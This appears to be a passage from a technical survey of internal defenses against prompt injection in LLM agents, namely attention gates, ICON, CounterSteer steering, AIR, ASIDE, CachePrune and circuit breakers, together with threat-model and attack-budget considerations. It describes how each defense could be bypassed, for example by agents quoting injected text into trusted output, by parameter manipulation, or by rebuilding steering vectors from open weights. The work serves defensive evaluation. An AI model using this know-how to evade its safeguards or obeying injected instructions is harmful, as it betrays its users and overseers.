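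| | Trusted | Untrusted | Template | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Gate | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Attention × gate | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.585 |
| After rescaling | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Only differences between gates matter, because if all three gates were 0.5, the rescaling would cancel them out. In Llama-3.3-70B, an input whose tokens all have the same label therefore produces exactly the same result as in the original model. This guarantee doesn't fully hold in GPT-OSS-20B after training, because its heads can also assign attention to an empty slot, called a sink, which requires an extra gate per label.

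Shilov and colleagues start with every g at 1, which makes every gate 0.73 and leaves the model unchanged. They freeze the model's own weights and train only the gates, using SecAlign's pairs of desirable and undesirable answers and its objective, direct preference optimization. Training the gates for GPT-OSS-20B took one pass through about 16,400 pairs. The pairs are single exchanges, not agent runs, so the defense depends on the trained gates also working on tool results.

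### What the gates learned

Most heads learned to turn away from untrusted text, but a minority learned to read more of it. Shilov and colleagues suspected that this minority helps the model notice injections. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarize emails and flag any injected instructions, then repeated the test with only some of the gates switched on:

| Gates switched on | Injections flagged |
|---|---|
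| None | 11.0% |
| Only those that turn away from untrusted text | 3.6% |
| Only those that turn toward it | 28.2% |
| All | 3.1% |

The model obeyed the injection in fewer than 1% of cases in all four versions, so this test provides little evidence about protection. It does support the idea that the minority of heads helps with detection. However, the fully gated agent was less likely than the original to warn its user about an attack.

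The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a token's hidden state to predict whether it came from the user or a tool. With the gates on, the probes identified tool results more accurately, and injected instructions looked less like the user's words. The gates act only on attention, but they also seem to change how later layers represent the text.

### What an attacker has to overcome

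A gate of 0.1 adds ln 0.1, or about −2.3, to the score of every untrusted token. If an attacker finds wording that scores 2.3 higher in that head, the injection regains its original share of attention. Using ten times as many tokens at the original score would have the same effect, because each would carry a tenth of the weight.

Language models already block attention completely to stop tokens from reading ahead during training. They add −∞ to the scores of later tokens, which makes those attention weights exactly zero whatever the text. A learned gate can get close to zero but never reaches it. However, blocking untrusted text completely in every head would leave the agent unable to read its email.

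Raising the attention score by 2.3 in one head may be easy, but Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120 heads with different gates, and wording that raises the score in one head may lower it in another. However, the attacker only needs to restore enough of the original attention to produce the wrong tool call. It's impossible to tell from the arithmetic alone how hard that is. In Shilov and colleagues' white-box test, the gates roughly tripled the computation needed for 50% success, so they seem to hinder attacks more than prevent them.

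The gates add a fixed number to each score, so an attacker can compute gradients through the defended model as easily as through the original. If a gradient attack fails, the reason is therefore unlikely to be gradient masking, which many image-classifier defenses caused.

An attacker may also be able to avoid the handicap. The model's own output counts as trusted, so if the agent quotes an injected instruction while reasoning about an email, later tokens attend to the copy through the trusted gate. A tester should therefore check the agent's intermediate text as well as its tool calls. The gates also treat an attacker's text like the user's if the operator wrongly labels a tool as trusted and the attacker can write to it.

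Parameter manipulation poses a different problem because the false value is data, not an instruction. To pay a bill, for example, the agent has to read the account number on it, and a gate strong enough to hide a false number would also hide a correct one. Russinovich counts both tool hijacks and parameter manipulation as compromise, and separately tracks "contamination", in which injected text leaks into a legitimate call that the attacker wasn't targeting. A test that counts only calls to the attacker's tool would miss parameter manipulation and contamination.

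### Why one gate for all heads is not enough

A simpler defense reduces attention to untrusted text by the same factor in every head, with no training. The factor is the weight of an untrusted token relative to a trusted one with the same attention score. Shilov and colleagues tested several factors on GPT-OSS-20B, using AgentDojo and a newer benchmark called AgentDyn. The table gives utility under attack first and ASR second.

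| Defense | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% / 23.8% | 47.3% / 38.2% |
| Same factor everywhere, 0.24 | 60.8% / 11.1% | 50.5% / 24.3% |
| Same factor everywhere, 0.09 | 50.8% / 1.5% | 31.6% / 5.0% |
| Same factor everywhere, 0.04 | 22.6% / under 0.4% | 2.7% / under 0.4% |
| Learned gates | 59.6% / 1.1% | 50.2% / 8.9% or 45.9% / 3.9% |

The two AgentDyn results for learned gates come from models trained at different learning rates.

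Mild suppression raised utility under attack, presumably because a hijacked agent often fails at the user's task, but it stopped only about half of the successful attacks on AgentDojo. A factor of 0.09, close to the gate in the worked example, stopped nearly all of them but left utility about nine percentage points lower than with the learned gates. The difference was larger on AgentDyn, and at a factor of 0.04 the agent could hardly do its work.

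Learning a separate table for each head therefore preserves much more of the agent's usefulness at a similar ASR. However, the comparison used static attacks, so it doesn't show that learned gates are harder to defeat than uniform ones when an attacker optimizes against them.

### ICON: detect first, then suppress

A detection-gated defense intervenes only when its detector detects an attack. *ICON* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one based on the idea that a successful injection makes a model focus its attention on a few tokens, whereas ordinary agent work draws on a long context.

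They measure this with entropy, which is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. For each token that the model writes, and for each head, they compute

E = −(1/log N) Σ aⱼ log aⱼ

where N is the number of tokens in the context and aⱼ is the attention paid to token j. Dividing by log N keeps E between 0 and 1. The Focus Intensity Score is 1 minus the average of E over everything the model has written. With only four tokens in the context, equal attention to each would give a score of 0, and weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would give about 0.88.

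ICON uses this score to choose the most informative layers. For each head in those layers, it records the minimum, mean and standard deviation of the entropy. Four layers of 32 heads each would yield 384 numbers, which a small neural network (31,553 parameters) classifies as attack or no attack. Wang and colleagues trained the network on 255 examples in under two minutes.

If the detector reports an attack, ICON reduces the largest attention weights in the heads that look abnormal. The setting τ determines what fraction of the weights to reduce, and γ determines by how much. With 1,000 tokens in the context and τ at 1%, ICON would multiply the ten largest weights by γ, which is below 1, leaving relatively more attention for the other tokens. It selects tokens by weight alone, regardless of their source, so it may also suppress part of the user's request. Wang and colleagues say that this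 step comes before the softmax, but their formula multiplies attention weights, which exist only after it, so anyone reproducing ICON must choose which version to test.

The purpose of suppression is to let the agent continue. Many detectors simply stop the task when they find an attack, which protects the user but leaves the work undone. On Qwen-3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, Wang and colleagues compared ICON with Qwen3Guard, a much larger detector:

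| Defense | Average ASR | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| ICON | 0.4% | 53.8% |

ICON's average ASR was 0.3% on both of the other text models they tested.

### What ICON's adaptive test consisted of

Wang and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker, who has no access to the model's internals but may know something about the agent's task. Two of their three attacks were standard prompts, and they call only the third, TrojanTools, adaptive. In an adaptive attack, as they describe it, a language model chooses a malicious tool call that fits the agent's current task, then rewrites the injection based on how the agent responded to earlier attempts. *AdapTools*, a 2026 attack paper, also adapts its attacks to the agent's context, on the grounds that an unrelated tool call is easy to recognize as suspicious.

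TrojanTools therefore adapts to the agent and its task, but the reported test did not optimize the injections against ICON's detector or its suppression step, so by the usual definition it was not an adaptive attack on ICON. The detector had also been trained on TrojanTools examples. ICON reduced the ASR of TrojanTools on Qwen-3-8B from 42.7% to 1.2%, which is good evidence that it works against attackers who are unaware of it, but little evidence of how well it works against attackers who know the defense.

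The detector's results on unfamiliar benchmarks are more informative. It caught 97% to 98% of attacks on AgentDojo, but only 80% of those on InjecAgent with Qwen-3-8B and 85% with Llama-3.1-8B. If the detector were equally likely to miss attacks that would succeed and attacks that would fail, missing one in five would reduce an undefended ASR of 32.7% to about 6.5%, not 0.4%. The detection rate and the 0.4% ASR may come from different test cases. Or most of the missed attacks may have been ones that would have failed anyway, since Wang and colleagues expect concentrated attention mainly when an injection succeeds.

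### How always-on and detection-gated defenses fail

An always-on gate affects every task that involves untrusted text, including harmless ones. If it is too strong, the agent loses information it needs, as the uniform suppression test showed. A detection-gated defense changes the model's processing only after an alarm, so it can intervene more strongly, but it gives no protection when the detector misses an attack. ICON has this weakness, whereas in Heads of Security an attack that beats one head's gate is still hindered by the gates on the other heads.

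This makes the detector's accuracy on realistic agent tasks crucial. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) ran Attention Tracker on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, where injections sit inside long, structured tool results. Its average AUROC across five models was 0.57, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.97 on a set of single prompts.

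Part of the explanation is that heads behave differently in agent tasks. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads paid proportionally more attention to the user's request during an attack. Attention Tracker keeps only heads that pay proportionally less, so it discards that evidence. Kawasaki and Lee built a classifier that uses every head and weights it by how well it separates attacks from harmless inputs. Its AUROC on AgentDojo rose to 0.94 when they trained it on AgentDojo examples, but was only 0.62 to 0.65 when they trained it on any of the other benchmarks. They had just 51 AgentDojo examples, so the exact figures are uncertain. ICON's detector, which uses different features, did transfer well to AgentDojo, so poor transfer isn't inevitable. Still, an operator can't assume that a detector will work on a new kind of task.

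False alarms accumulate over an agent's task. If an agent reads 20 tool results per task and the errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1.4% per result disrupts about 25% of harmless tasks, and a rate of 10% disrupts about 88%. ICON responds to a false alarm more mildly than by stopping the task, but it still suppresses the tokens that the model was relying on most. Wang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate in their main results, so it is unclear how much false alarms would disrupt everyday use.

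An attacker who knows about ICON's detector has to write an injection that hijacks the agent while keeping attention spread out enough to look normal. These two aims could conflict, which may make the attack difficult. But the image detector in "The Odds are Odd" relied on a similar conflict, and it failed when Tramèr and colleagues made attack images whose scores matched those of ordinary images.

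Gradient attacks on ICON also need more care than those on Heads of Security. The detector's yes-or-no decision and the choice of which weights to suppress are both abrupt steps, which can mask gradients as k-winners-take-all did. A tester can instead use the detector's continuous score before the threshold. The tester should also attack the model with suppression permanently on, because an attack that succeeds under that condition would succeed even if the detector were perfect.

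## Defenses that alter hidden states and layers

Besides changing attention, a defense can edit the residual stream through activation steering. Researchers find a direction in the residual stream associated with some behavior, then add or subtract a vector along it while the model runs. In September 2026, Russinovich applied this to prompt injection with CounterSteer, a defense that pushes every token of a tool result away from the direction associated with following an injected instruction.

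### Finding the direction

The recipe has five steps, and the operator has to repeat them for each model.

The method starts with pairs of episodes that are alike except that the model follows the injected instruction in one and resists it in the other. Russinovich produces them by varying the injection's wording, the action it requests and the authority it claims, from none to an explicit statement that it replaces earlier instructions. The context also varies, and in some episodes it grants authority to the injected text. Without these episodes, the direction didn't generalize. For GPT-OSS-20B, 24 samples, each in 24 variants, gave 576 episodes. Software records the residual stream at the injected tokens, averages it over those tokens, and subtracts the average of comparable episodes so that the email's topic doesn't influence the result.

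The second step computes a difference in means at each layer:

d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Here μ₁ is the average hidden state when the model follows the injection, μ₀ is the average when it resists, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. If μ₁ were (5, 2) and μ₀ were (1, 2), d would be (1, 0). One could instead train a classifier on the two groups and use its weights as the direction. Russinovich prefers the difference in means because a classifier's weights give the direction that best separates the groups, which may not be the direction in which the hidden states move.

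The third step is to screen candidate directions. A good direction should come out much the same when computed from separate parts of the data. Russinovich looks for a cosine similarity of about 0.70 (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular ones). The direction should also distinguish injections the model followed from those it resisted, with an AUROC of about 0.65, when tested on a level of claimed authority that was left out of the fit. These figures are used to rank candidates and are not strict limits. The direction chosen for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, scored only 0.31 to 0.33 for similarity but passed the later tests.

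The fourth step tests whether the vector causes the model to follow injections. Subtracting the vector from the injected tokens must make the model follow fewer injections, and adding it must make the model follow more. The agent must also keep acting, since an agent that does nothing would get a perfect security score. Adding the vector raised the attack success rate from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 62% to 83% on GLM-4.5-Air.

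This upward half is more convincing because random damage is unlikely to make a model follow more injections, whereas almost any large disturbance might stop it from completing an attack. Random vectors of matching size never raised the ASR in Russinovich's controls. Gemma-4-31B already followed every injection in its test, so only the downward half could be informative for that model.

In the last step, deployment, Russinovich recomputes the direction from all the samples and chooses which layers to edit and how strongly. The recipe now calls for leaving out one level of authority in this step too, but only one of the five deployed directions, the one for Llama-3.1-8B, was computed that way. For GPT-OSS-20B, the final vector also includes a small share of a second direction, which separates user text from tool text. The whole procedure took one day for Llama-3.1-8B.

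### The edit on a single token

At each chosen layer, CounterSteer replaces a token's residual-stream vector h with

h′ = ‖h‖ (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

The vector d is the direction from the recipe, scaled to length 1. σ is the standard deviation of the recorded hidden states along d, which sets a natural scale for the layer, and α is the dose, or how many of those standard deviations to subtract. Dividing by the new length and multiplying by the old one, ‖h‖, ensures that the edit turns the vector without changing its length.

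As a toy example, let d = (1, 0), σ = 0.5 and α = 8, so that ασ = 4:

| Token | h | h − 4d | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | (4, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Ordinary email text | (0, 5) | (−4, 5) | (−3.1, 3.9) |
| Injected instruction with a longer vector | (8, 6) | (4, 6) | (5.5, 8.3) |

The edit removes the first token's entire component along d. It also changes the ordinary token, which had no component along d, because CounterSteer does not distinguish attack tokens from others.

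The third row shows a possible weakness. Its vector has the same direction as the first row's but is twice as long, so the same subtraction turns it by 19 degrees instead of 53. An attacker who could lengthen the vectors of the injected words would weaken the defense. Russinovich estimated that a 25% increase would raise the success rate of one kind of parameter manipulation on GPT-OSS-20B from 9.6% to 59.6%. But none of the 14 kinds of text written to lengthen the instruction's vectors did so by more than 1%.

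CounterSteer edits only the tokens of tool results, and only during prefill, when the model processes its input before writing anything. The tokens the model then generates are not edited, but they do attend to the edited ones. If the context contains no tool result, the model behaves exactly as it would without the defense. The edit has no measurable effect on speed.

### Static results on five models

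Russinovich tested the defense on 180 AgentDojo cases and on four new sets of single-turn cases, in which the model reads one poisoned web page or tool record and then acts. Public benchmarks don't test parameter manipulation separately, so two of the new sets do. In the table, arrows show the change in ASR when the defense is added, and benign utility is a percentage of the undefended model's.

| Model | Layers edited | Single-turn ASR | AgentDojo ASR | Benign utility |
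|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12, 16, 20 | 59–98% → 0–13.5% | 47.5% → 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 8, 20, 32 | 52–100% → 0–17.3% | 48.9% → 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4, 28, 36 | 87–96% → 0–3.8% | 23.9% → 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 20, 24, 28 | 81% → 1.9% | 22.2% → 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12, 16, 20 | 21% → 3.8% | 10.0% → 5.0% | 100% |

The Llama figures are not very informative, because that model completes only about a quarter of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks even without a defense. Steering sometimes made GPT-OSS-20B write an unusual kind of space or dash, which AgentDojo's programs marked as wrong. The utility figure for that model is corrected for this. Without the correction, benign utility was 85.2%.

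On AgentDojo, every attack that still worked against GPT-OSS-20B involved delegated authority. In the 141 cases that did not, the attack success rate fell from 39% to zero. In the single-turn tests, parameter manipulation accounted for 10 of the 11 attacks that still worked against GPT-OSS-20B and 13 of the 16 against Qwen3-30B.

Steering can also make the content of a tool result harder for the model to use. Russinovich put exam questions inside a tool result and asked GPT-OSS-20B to answer them. Steering didn't change its accuracy on arithmetic problems but lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 81.0% to 70.2%. The model often compared the later options badly or kept quoting the question until it ran out of space.

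Much of this loss of utility may come from disturbing the hidden states at all, whatever the direction. In an earlier AgentDojo run, the fitted vector lowered benign utility by 14.5 percentage points, while two random vectors of the same size lowered it by 21.8 and 27.3. The fitted vector was better at stopping attacks. On one set of cases, it left an ASR of 2.6%, compared with 19.1% for a matched random vector. On other sets, however, the ASR with random vectors ranged from zero to 47.7%. A random vector can evidently stop attacks by luck, so comparing a steering defense with only one random vector provides very little evidence.

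All of these attacks were static. When attackers knew the defense, CounterSteer resisted gradient attacks well, but a simple search over mild wordings often succeeded at parameter manipulation.

### Why detecting an attack is not the same as controlling it

Most of the directions that Russinovich considered failed either screening or the causal test. Two failed the causal test despite passing every observational test. The first, a "prohibition" direction, cleanly separated held-out attacks, but steering along it left the attack success rate at about 30%. The second separates user text from tool text in Qwen3-30B. Steering along it had no effect on the attack success rate, although steering along the equivalent direction in GPT-OSS-20B did.

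For example, suppose an early layer computes whether the model will obey an injection and writes the answer, 1 or 0, into two coordinates of the residual stream. When the model writes its tool call, later layers read only the first coordinate. A probe on the second coordinate would detect every attack, with an AUROC of 1, but setting that coordinate to zero would not change the tool call. In Russinovich's view, the prohibition direction likewise reflected the outcome of the model's decision, not its cause.

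A probe's high accuracy is therefore no evidence that editing the model along the probe's direction will protect it. A defense can still use such a probe to detect attacks, but its response to a detection must then stop the attack by itself. AGRI, a detection-gated defense from 2026, responds by inserting a warning into the model's reasoning. Russinovich built a version of it whose probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on two models. Under adaptive attack, the probe often fired and the warning appeared, but the model still carried out the attack.

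If a probe reads something that merely accompanies a hijack, an attacker may be able to remove that sign and keep the hijack. Evading a probe that reads the cause should probably also weaken the attack. Passing a causal test is therefore some evidence of robustness, and developers of probe-based defenses should report one. The test can't rule out a second cause of the same behavior that it didn't cover.

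Parameter manipulation looks like such a case. Probes on the injected text predicted little better than chance whether the model would adopt a false value (an AUROC of 0.53), but probes at the point where the model wrote the value reached 0.82 to 0.90. Russinovich then tried steering at every token the model wrote. This again did little to stop the attacks, which succeeded in 4 of 65 cases with steering and 5 of 65 without it.

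Transcripts suggest why. The model first quotes the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopts it, typically writing the false value about 1,300 characters into its response. By then the instruction is part of the model's own text, which CounterSteer doesn't edit.

CounterSteer requires the operator to know exactly where each tool result begins and ends. It doesn't cover text from a poisoned web page that a user pastes into their own message. It also assumes that attackers can't write outside the marked text and can't find an injection that works without moving the hidden states along d. The first assumption depends on ordinary software security. The second is an empirical question, and mildly worded parameter manipulation shows that it doesn't always hold.

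### AIR: a trust signal at every layer

CounterSteer looks for a direction that already matters to a finished model. One can instead add a signal of one's own and train the model to respond to it. Earlier defenses did this at the input, either with special markers around untrusted text or with Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), which adds a learned vector to each token according to its source. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that such a signal loses its effect as it passes through the layers. Their defense, AIR, adds it again at each one:

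x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + sⱼ(kᵢ)

Here xᵢⱼ is the vector of token i as it enters layer j, kᵢ is the token's privilege level, and sⱼ(kᵢ) is the vector that layer j has learned for that level. At a given layer, every token from an email gets the same learned vector, regardless of the token's content. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. With three levels and one extra addition after the last layer, AIR needs 33 × 3 × 4,096 = 405,504 new parameters, about 0.005% of the model.

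The vectors start out random, so they get their meaning from training. Kariyappa and Suh first trained each model to follow instructions, then trained it on examples with injected instructions in the data. One version of this second stage used the same preference method as SecAlign. The vectors also had to be large enough to affect the model. Qwen2.5-7B has much larger hidden states than the Llama models, and AIR worked poorly on it until the researchers made the initial vectors five times larger.

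AIR gives system and user text the highest privilege, data the next highest, and the model's own output the lowest. Heads of Security instead treats the model's output as trusted. In principle, AIR's ordering should be safer against an injection that the model quotes in its reasoning and then obeys. But Kariyappa and Suh trained and tested AIR only on single exchanges with no tool calls, so their results don't show whether the ordering helps an agent.

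The four hand-written attacks don't distinguish AIR from the alternatives either. The injection asked the model to print "hacked!", which is easy to score, but even models without adversarial training obeyed at most 3.8% of the time. With AIR, ISE or markers, the rate was never above 1%. The designs did differ on SEP, a dataset that tests whether a model obeys an extra instruction placed among its instructions but ignores it in the data. AIR did best on this test. It also resisted gradient attacks best, although some still succeeded.

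AIR requires a privilege label for every token, so the operator must know where the data begins and ends. The attacker must not be able to change the labels. Even correct labels don't guarantee that the model will ignore an instruction, because the text's own contribution remains in the residual stream and might outweigh the added vector.

### ASIDE: rotated embeddings

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, mark untrusted text just once, but in a way that is hard to overlook. Before the first layer, a model looks up an embedding for each token, which is its starting vector. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees:

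(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

For example, (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), which has the same length and is perpendicular to the original. Every word in the vocabulary has two forms, one for instructions and one for data, and ASIDE needs no new parameters. Of the eight angles the researchers tried on Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

A model trained only on the usual embeddings needs further training to process the rotated ones, so Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and data. They compared these with models trained on the same examples, but with markers around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which. On BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections, ASIDE lowered the average ASR from 14.7% to 4.9% for text and from 15.3% to 8.8% for code. On another benchmark, StruQ, the ASR fell from 45.6%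 to 28.1% when the injection came after the data, and from 45% to 36% when it came both before and after. These gains are modest next to SecAlign's, but ASIDE's training examples contained no attacks.

Zverev and colleagues then tested how well a probe could tell instructions from data inside Llama-3.1-8B. With the rotation, the probe was perfectly accurate right after the embeddings, and it remained more accurate in later layers than with ISE or an ordinary model. Given Russinovich's findings, that alone wouldn't show that the rotation protects anything. But they also ran a causal test. When they left the prompts unchanged and gave the injected tokens their unrotated embeddings, the model obeyed those tokens nearly twice as often.

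The operator has to divide the input into instructions and data before the model sees it. An email program, for instance, would label the user's request as instructions and every email as data. Zverev and colleagues point out that nothing an attacker writes in an email can then prevent the rotation. Even a forged marker would be rotated, so it would look different from a real one.

However, an attacker only needs to find text that the model still obeys after ASIDE's rotation. In one StruQ test, more than a quarter of the attacks did this without using any knowledge of the defense. The rotation is also a smooth operation, as are the additions in AIR and CounterSteer, so an attacker with the weights can compute gradients through all three. Like AIR, ASIDE was tested only on single exchanges, so the results don't show whether the model can still use tools.

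### CachePrune: removing parts of the model's memory of a text

While a model processes its input, it stores every token's keys and values in a cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. CachePrune deletes selected components of the cached vectors for untrusted text. If a token has the key (2, 1) and a later token's query is (1, 3), their attention score before scaling is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Removing the key's second component would reduce the score to 2. Deleting components of a value instead limits what an attention head can pass on after it has attended to the token.

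CachePrune aims to delete the components that make the model treat text as an instruction and keep those that carry the text's content. It chooses them by attribution, estimating how much each component contributes to the model obeying a text instead of treating it as data. It measures this at the first token of the response, which did not suit models that reason before they act when Russinovich reimplemented the method. The first token was the same whether the model obeyed the text or treated it as data, so the measured difference was exactly zero. The responses diverged only 4 to 36 tokens later.

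In that reimplementation, CachePrune reduced GPT-OSS-20B's ASR on AgentDojo from 48.3% to 21.6% and kept 88.7% of its benign utility. In the same comparison, CounterSteer reduced ASR to 9.1% and kept 90.6% of benign utility. The original CachePrune may do better, because the developer of a competing defense ran this test and had no public code to check the reimplementation against.

To use CachePrune, a defender must know which cached tokens came from external sources, but not which of them contain an attack. The defense relies on a fixed set of components being responsible for instruction-following, even in attacks unlike those used to choose the set. An attacker who knows which components were removed can search for wording that makes the model follow instructions through the remaining ones.

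### Circuit breakers: rerouting harmful states

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) target the hidden states underlying a model's harmful output instead of marking untrusted text. They fine-tune the model on two sets of examples, one of harmful responses and one of ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals. For each example, they compare the original model's hidden state r with the hidden state r′ of the model being trained.

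On harmful examples, the loss is max(0, cos(r, r′)), the cosine similarity between the original hidden state r and the new state r′, with negative values set to 0. If r = (3, 4), a nearly unchanged r′ of (4, 3) gives a loss of 0.96, while a perpendicular r′ of (4, −3) gives 0. Training therefore turns harmful states until they are perpendicular to the original states, and no further. On ordinary examples, the loss is the distance ‖r − r′‖, which keeps those states where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with the two weighted equally. If the method works, a model that begins a harmful answer soon produces nonsense or stops.

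Zou and colleagues tested mostly jailbreaks, in which the user tries to obtain a harmful answer. On Llama-3-8B, the average rate of harmful responses fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no drop in its score on a test of general conversation. They also reported fewer harmful actions by agents.

Circuit breakers don't require a boundary between trusted and untrusted text, which helps when the software can't track sources reliably. But this also limits their use against injections. Sending an email or paying a bill is harmless in itself and becomes an attack only because the user didn't ask for it, which a defense that ignores the source of an instruction can't detect. Training the model to break down whenever it sends money would block the user's own payments as well as the attacker's. At best, circuit breakers can block injected requests for actions that would be wrong no matter who asked.

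Zou and colleagues argue that the method should work against any attack, because the harmful states are the same however the attacker causes them. This holds only if an attacker can't reach harmful output through states the training examples didn't cover. A month later, Schwinn (2024) reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that a few changes to an attack on the model's input embeddings raised its success rate to 100%.

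## Deciding what the attacker knows, wants and can spend

Schwinn's attack on circuit breakers edited the model's input embeddings directly, which an attacker who can only send the agent emails cannot do. Whether such a result counts against a defense depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls, knows, wants and can spend. Testers should write the threat model down before they run any attacks, because otherwise a developer can declare each successful attack out of scope afterward.

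Researchers mostly agree on what the attacker controls. Russinovich lets the attacker write anything that reaches the model through tool results, but not the system prompt, the user's message, the tool definitions or the sampling settings. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) study limits on tools in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Their attacker controls at least one source of untrusted text but cannot change the model's weights. Researchers disagree more about what the attacker may know.

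### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has the whole design. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily replace, has to stay hidden. Security through obscurity, which relies on keeping the design secret, fails as soon as somebody leaks the design or works it out. Kerckhoffs's principle is still one of the main design principles of modern ciphers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies it to machine learning, saying that testers should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defense works.

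Developers can still keep some things secret. Athalye and colleagues say these can include the weights, the training data and any random choices the defense makes while running. But they find a threat model convincing only if the attacker at least knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can query the defended model.

Releasing a defense with open weights makes its parameters public. Shilov and colleagues released their gated models, and Russinovich released the steering vectors for all five models. An attacker can download either defense and practice attacks on their own copy without the victim noticing.

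A steering vector would make a poor secret key, even if an operator fitted it privately. It has to match the way the model represents following an injection, and the published method describes how to find that direction. A cryptographic key, by contrast, is random, so knowing the cipher doesn't help anyone guess it, and its owner can replace it at any time.

Russinovich reran the recipe on GPT-OSS-20B as an attacker would. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.974 to 0.977 with the deployed ones. This case favored the attacker because the released software always picks the same 24 samples. Adding 12 more samples lowered the similarity to between 0.88 and 0.91, which is still very close, since two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity near 0. If the vector leaked, the operator couldn't just choose a different one.

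### Levels of access

Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only the finished output, attackers who also see the model's score for every possible token, and white-box attackers.

An internal defense has parameters of its own, so Russinovich divides white-box access further. One attacker has the public model and rebuilds the defense from the published recipe. A stronger attacker has the exact vector and dose that the operator uses. Combining the two schemes gives four levels:

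| Access | What the attacker has | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | The defended agent's text and tool calls | Rewording an injection and trying again |
| Output scores | Also the probability of each possible next token | Seeing whether a failed attempt came close |
| Rebuilt copy | The model's weights and a home-made version of the defense | Computing gradients through the copy, then trying the result on the real agent |
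| Exact parameters | The model's weights and the deployed defense | Computing gradients through the real defense |

Testing attackers with different levels of knowledge shows whether a defense depends on secrecy. If attacks built on a rebuilt copy of the defense fail but attacks built with the exact vector succeed, the defense depends on hiding that vector. If both fail with the same resources, secrecy probably contributes little.

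### How much knowledge to grant

The main argument for granting the attacker full knowledge is that a defense that withstands such an attacker also withstands any attacker who knows less. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* states that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. This holds for attackers because someone with the weights can always ignore them and try different wordings. But gradient attacks on text are unreliable, so a defense that withstands one may still fail against a black-box attack. A tester who grants full knowledge therefore still has to try black-box methods.

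The main argument against testing with such an attacker is that one may not exist. In *May I have your Attention?* (2025), Pandya, Labunets and colleagues attack fine-tuned defenses and let the attacker see the model's entire context, including the user's request, an assumption they call "often unrealistic". Someone who emails a stranger's agent doesn't know what the user will ask or which other emails the agent will read. They usually can't see the agent's answer either, only whether something happened, such as a payment arriving. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses the term "no-box" for an attacker with no knowledge of the model and no direct access to it. ICON's grey-box attacker, who may know something about the task but can't see inside the model, is somewhere in between.

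Separating knowledge of the defense from knowledge of the conversation resolves much of this disagreement. Kerckhoffs's principle applies to the defense, which is the same for every user and may leak. The user's request varies, so an attacker may well not know it. It is still fairly easy to guess, because many people ask an email assistant for similar things.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* allows a defender some secrets, provided that the attacker knows the distribution they come from and can't extract them through queries. For an agent, this suggests giving the attacker the exact defense and a sample of typical requests, then testing the finished injections on requests the attacker hasn't seen. A second test in which the attacker sees the full context would show how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the request.

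### Limits on length, tries and computation

Text has no counterpart to the ε of image tests, so the tester chooses any limit on an email's length. Pandya and colleagues note that models now accept tens of thousands of tokens and that a longer attack in an email or web page is likely to go unnoticed. SecAlign's developers let the attacker add 20 tokens to a hand-written injection. Pandya and colleagues tried 20 to 35 tokens and found that success generally rose with length, so a reported success rate means little without the length limit.

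An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of tries. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, working as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred tries would succeed more than 99% of the time. The tries evidently weren't independent, probably because some cases are much harder than others. A tester therefore has to measure the risk from repeated attacks, because it can't be calculated from the single-try rate.

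Tests of internal defenses have used very different budgets:

| Test | Budget |
|---|---|
| Russinovich, search over wordings | 24 wordings per case for each attacker goal |
| Russinovich, gradient attack on a rebuilt copy | 20 added tokens, 250 steps |
| Shilov and colleagues, gradient attack | 120 added tokens, 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per case |
| Shilov and colleagues, trained attacker model | 1,240 training steps with 80 attempts each |

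The last attack uses only the target's outputs, but its training takes 99,200 attempts. Nobody could send that many emails to one inbox without being noticed. But if the model's weights are open, an attacker can make these attempts on a private copy and then send a single email. A threat model should therefore set separate limits for practice attempts and attempts on the real agent.

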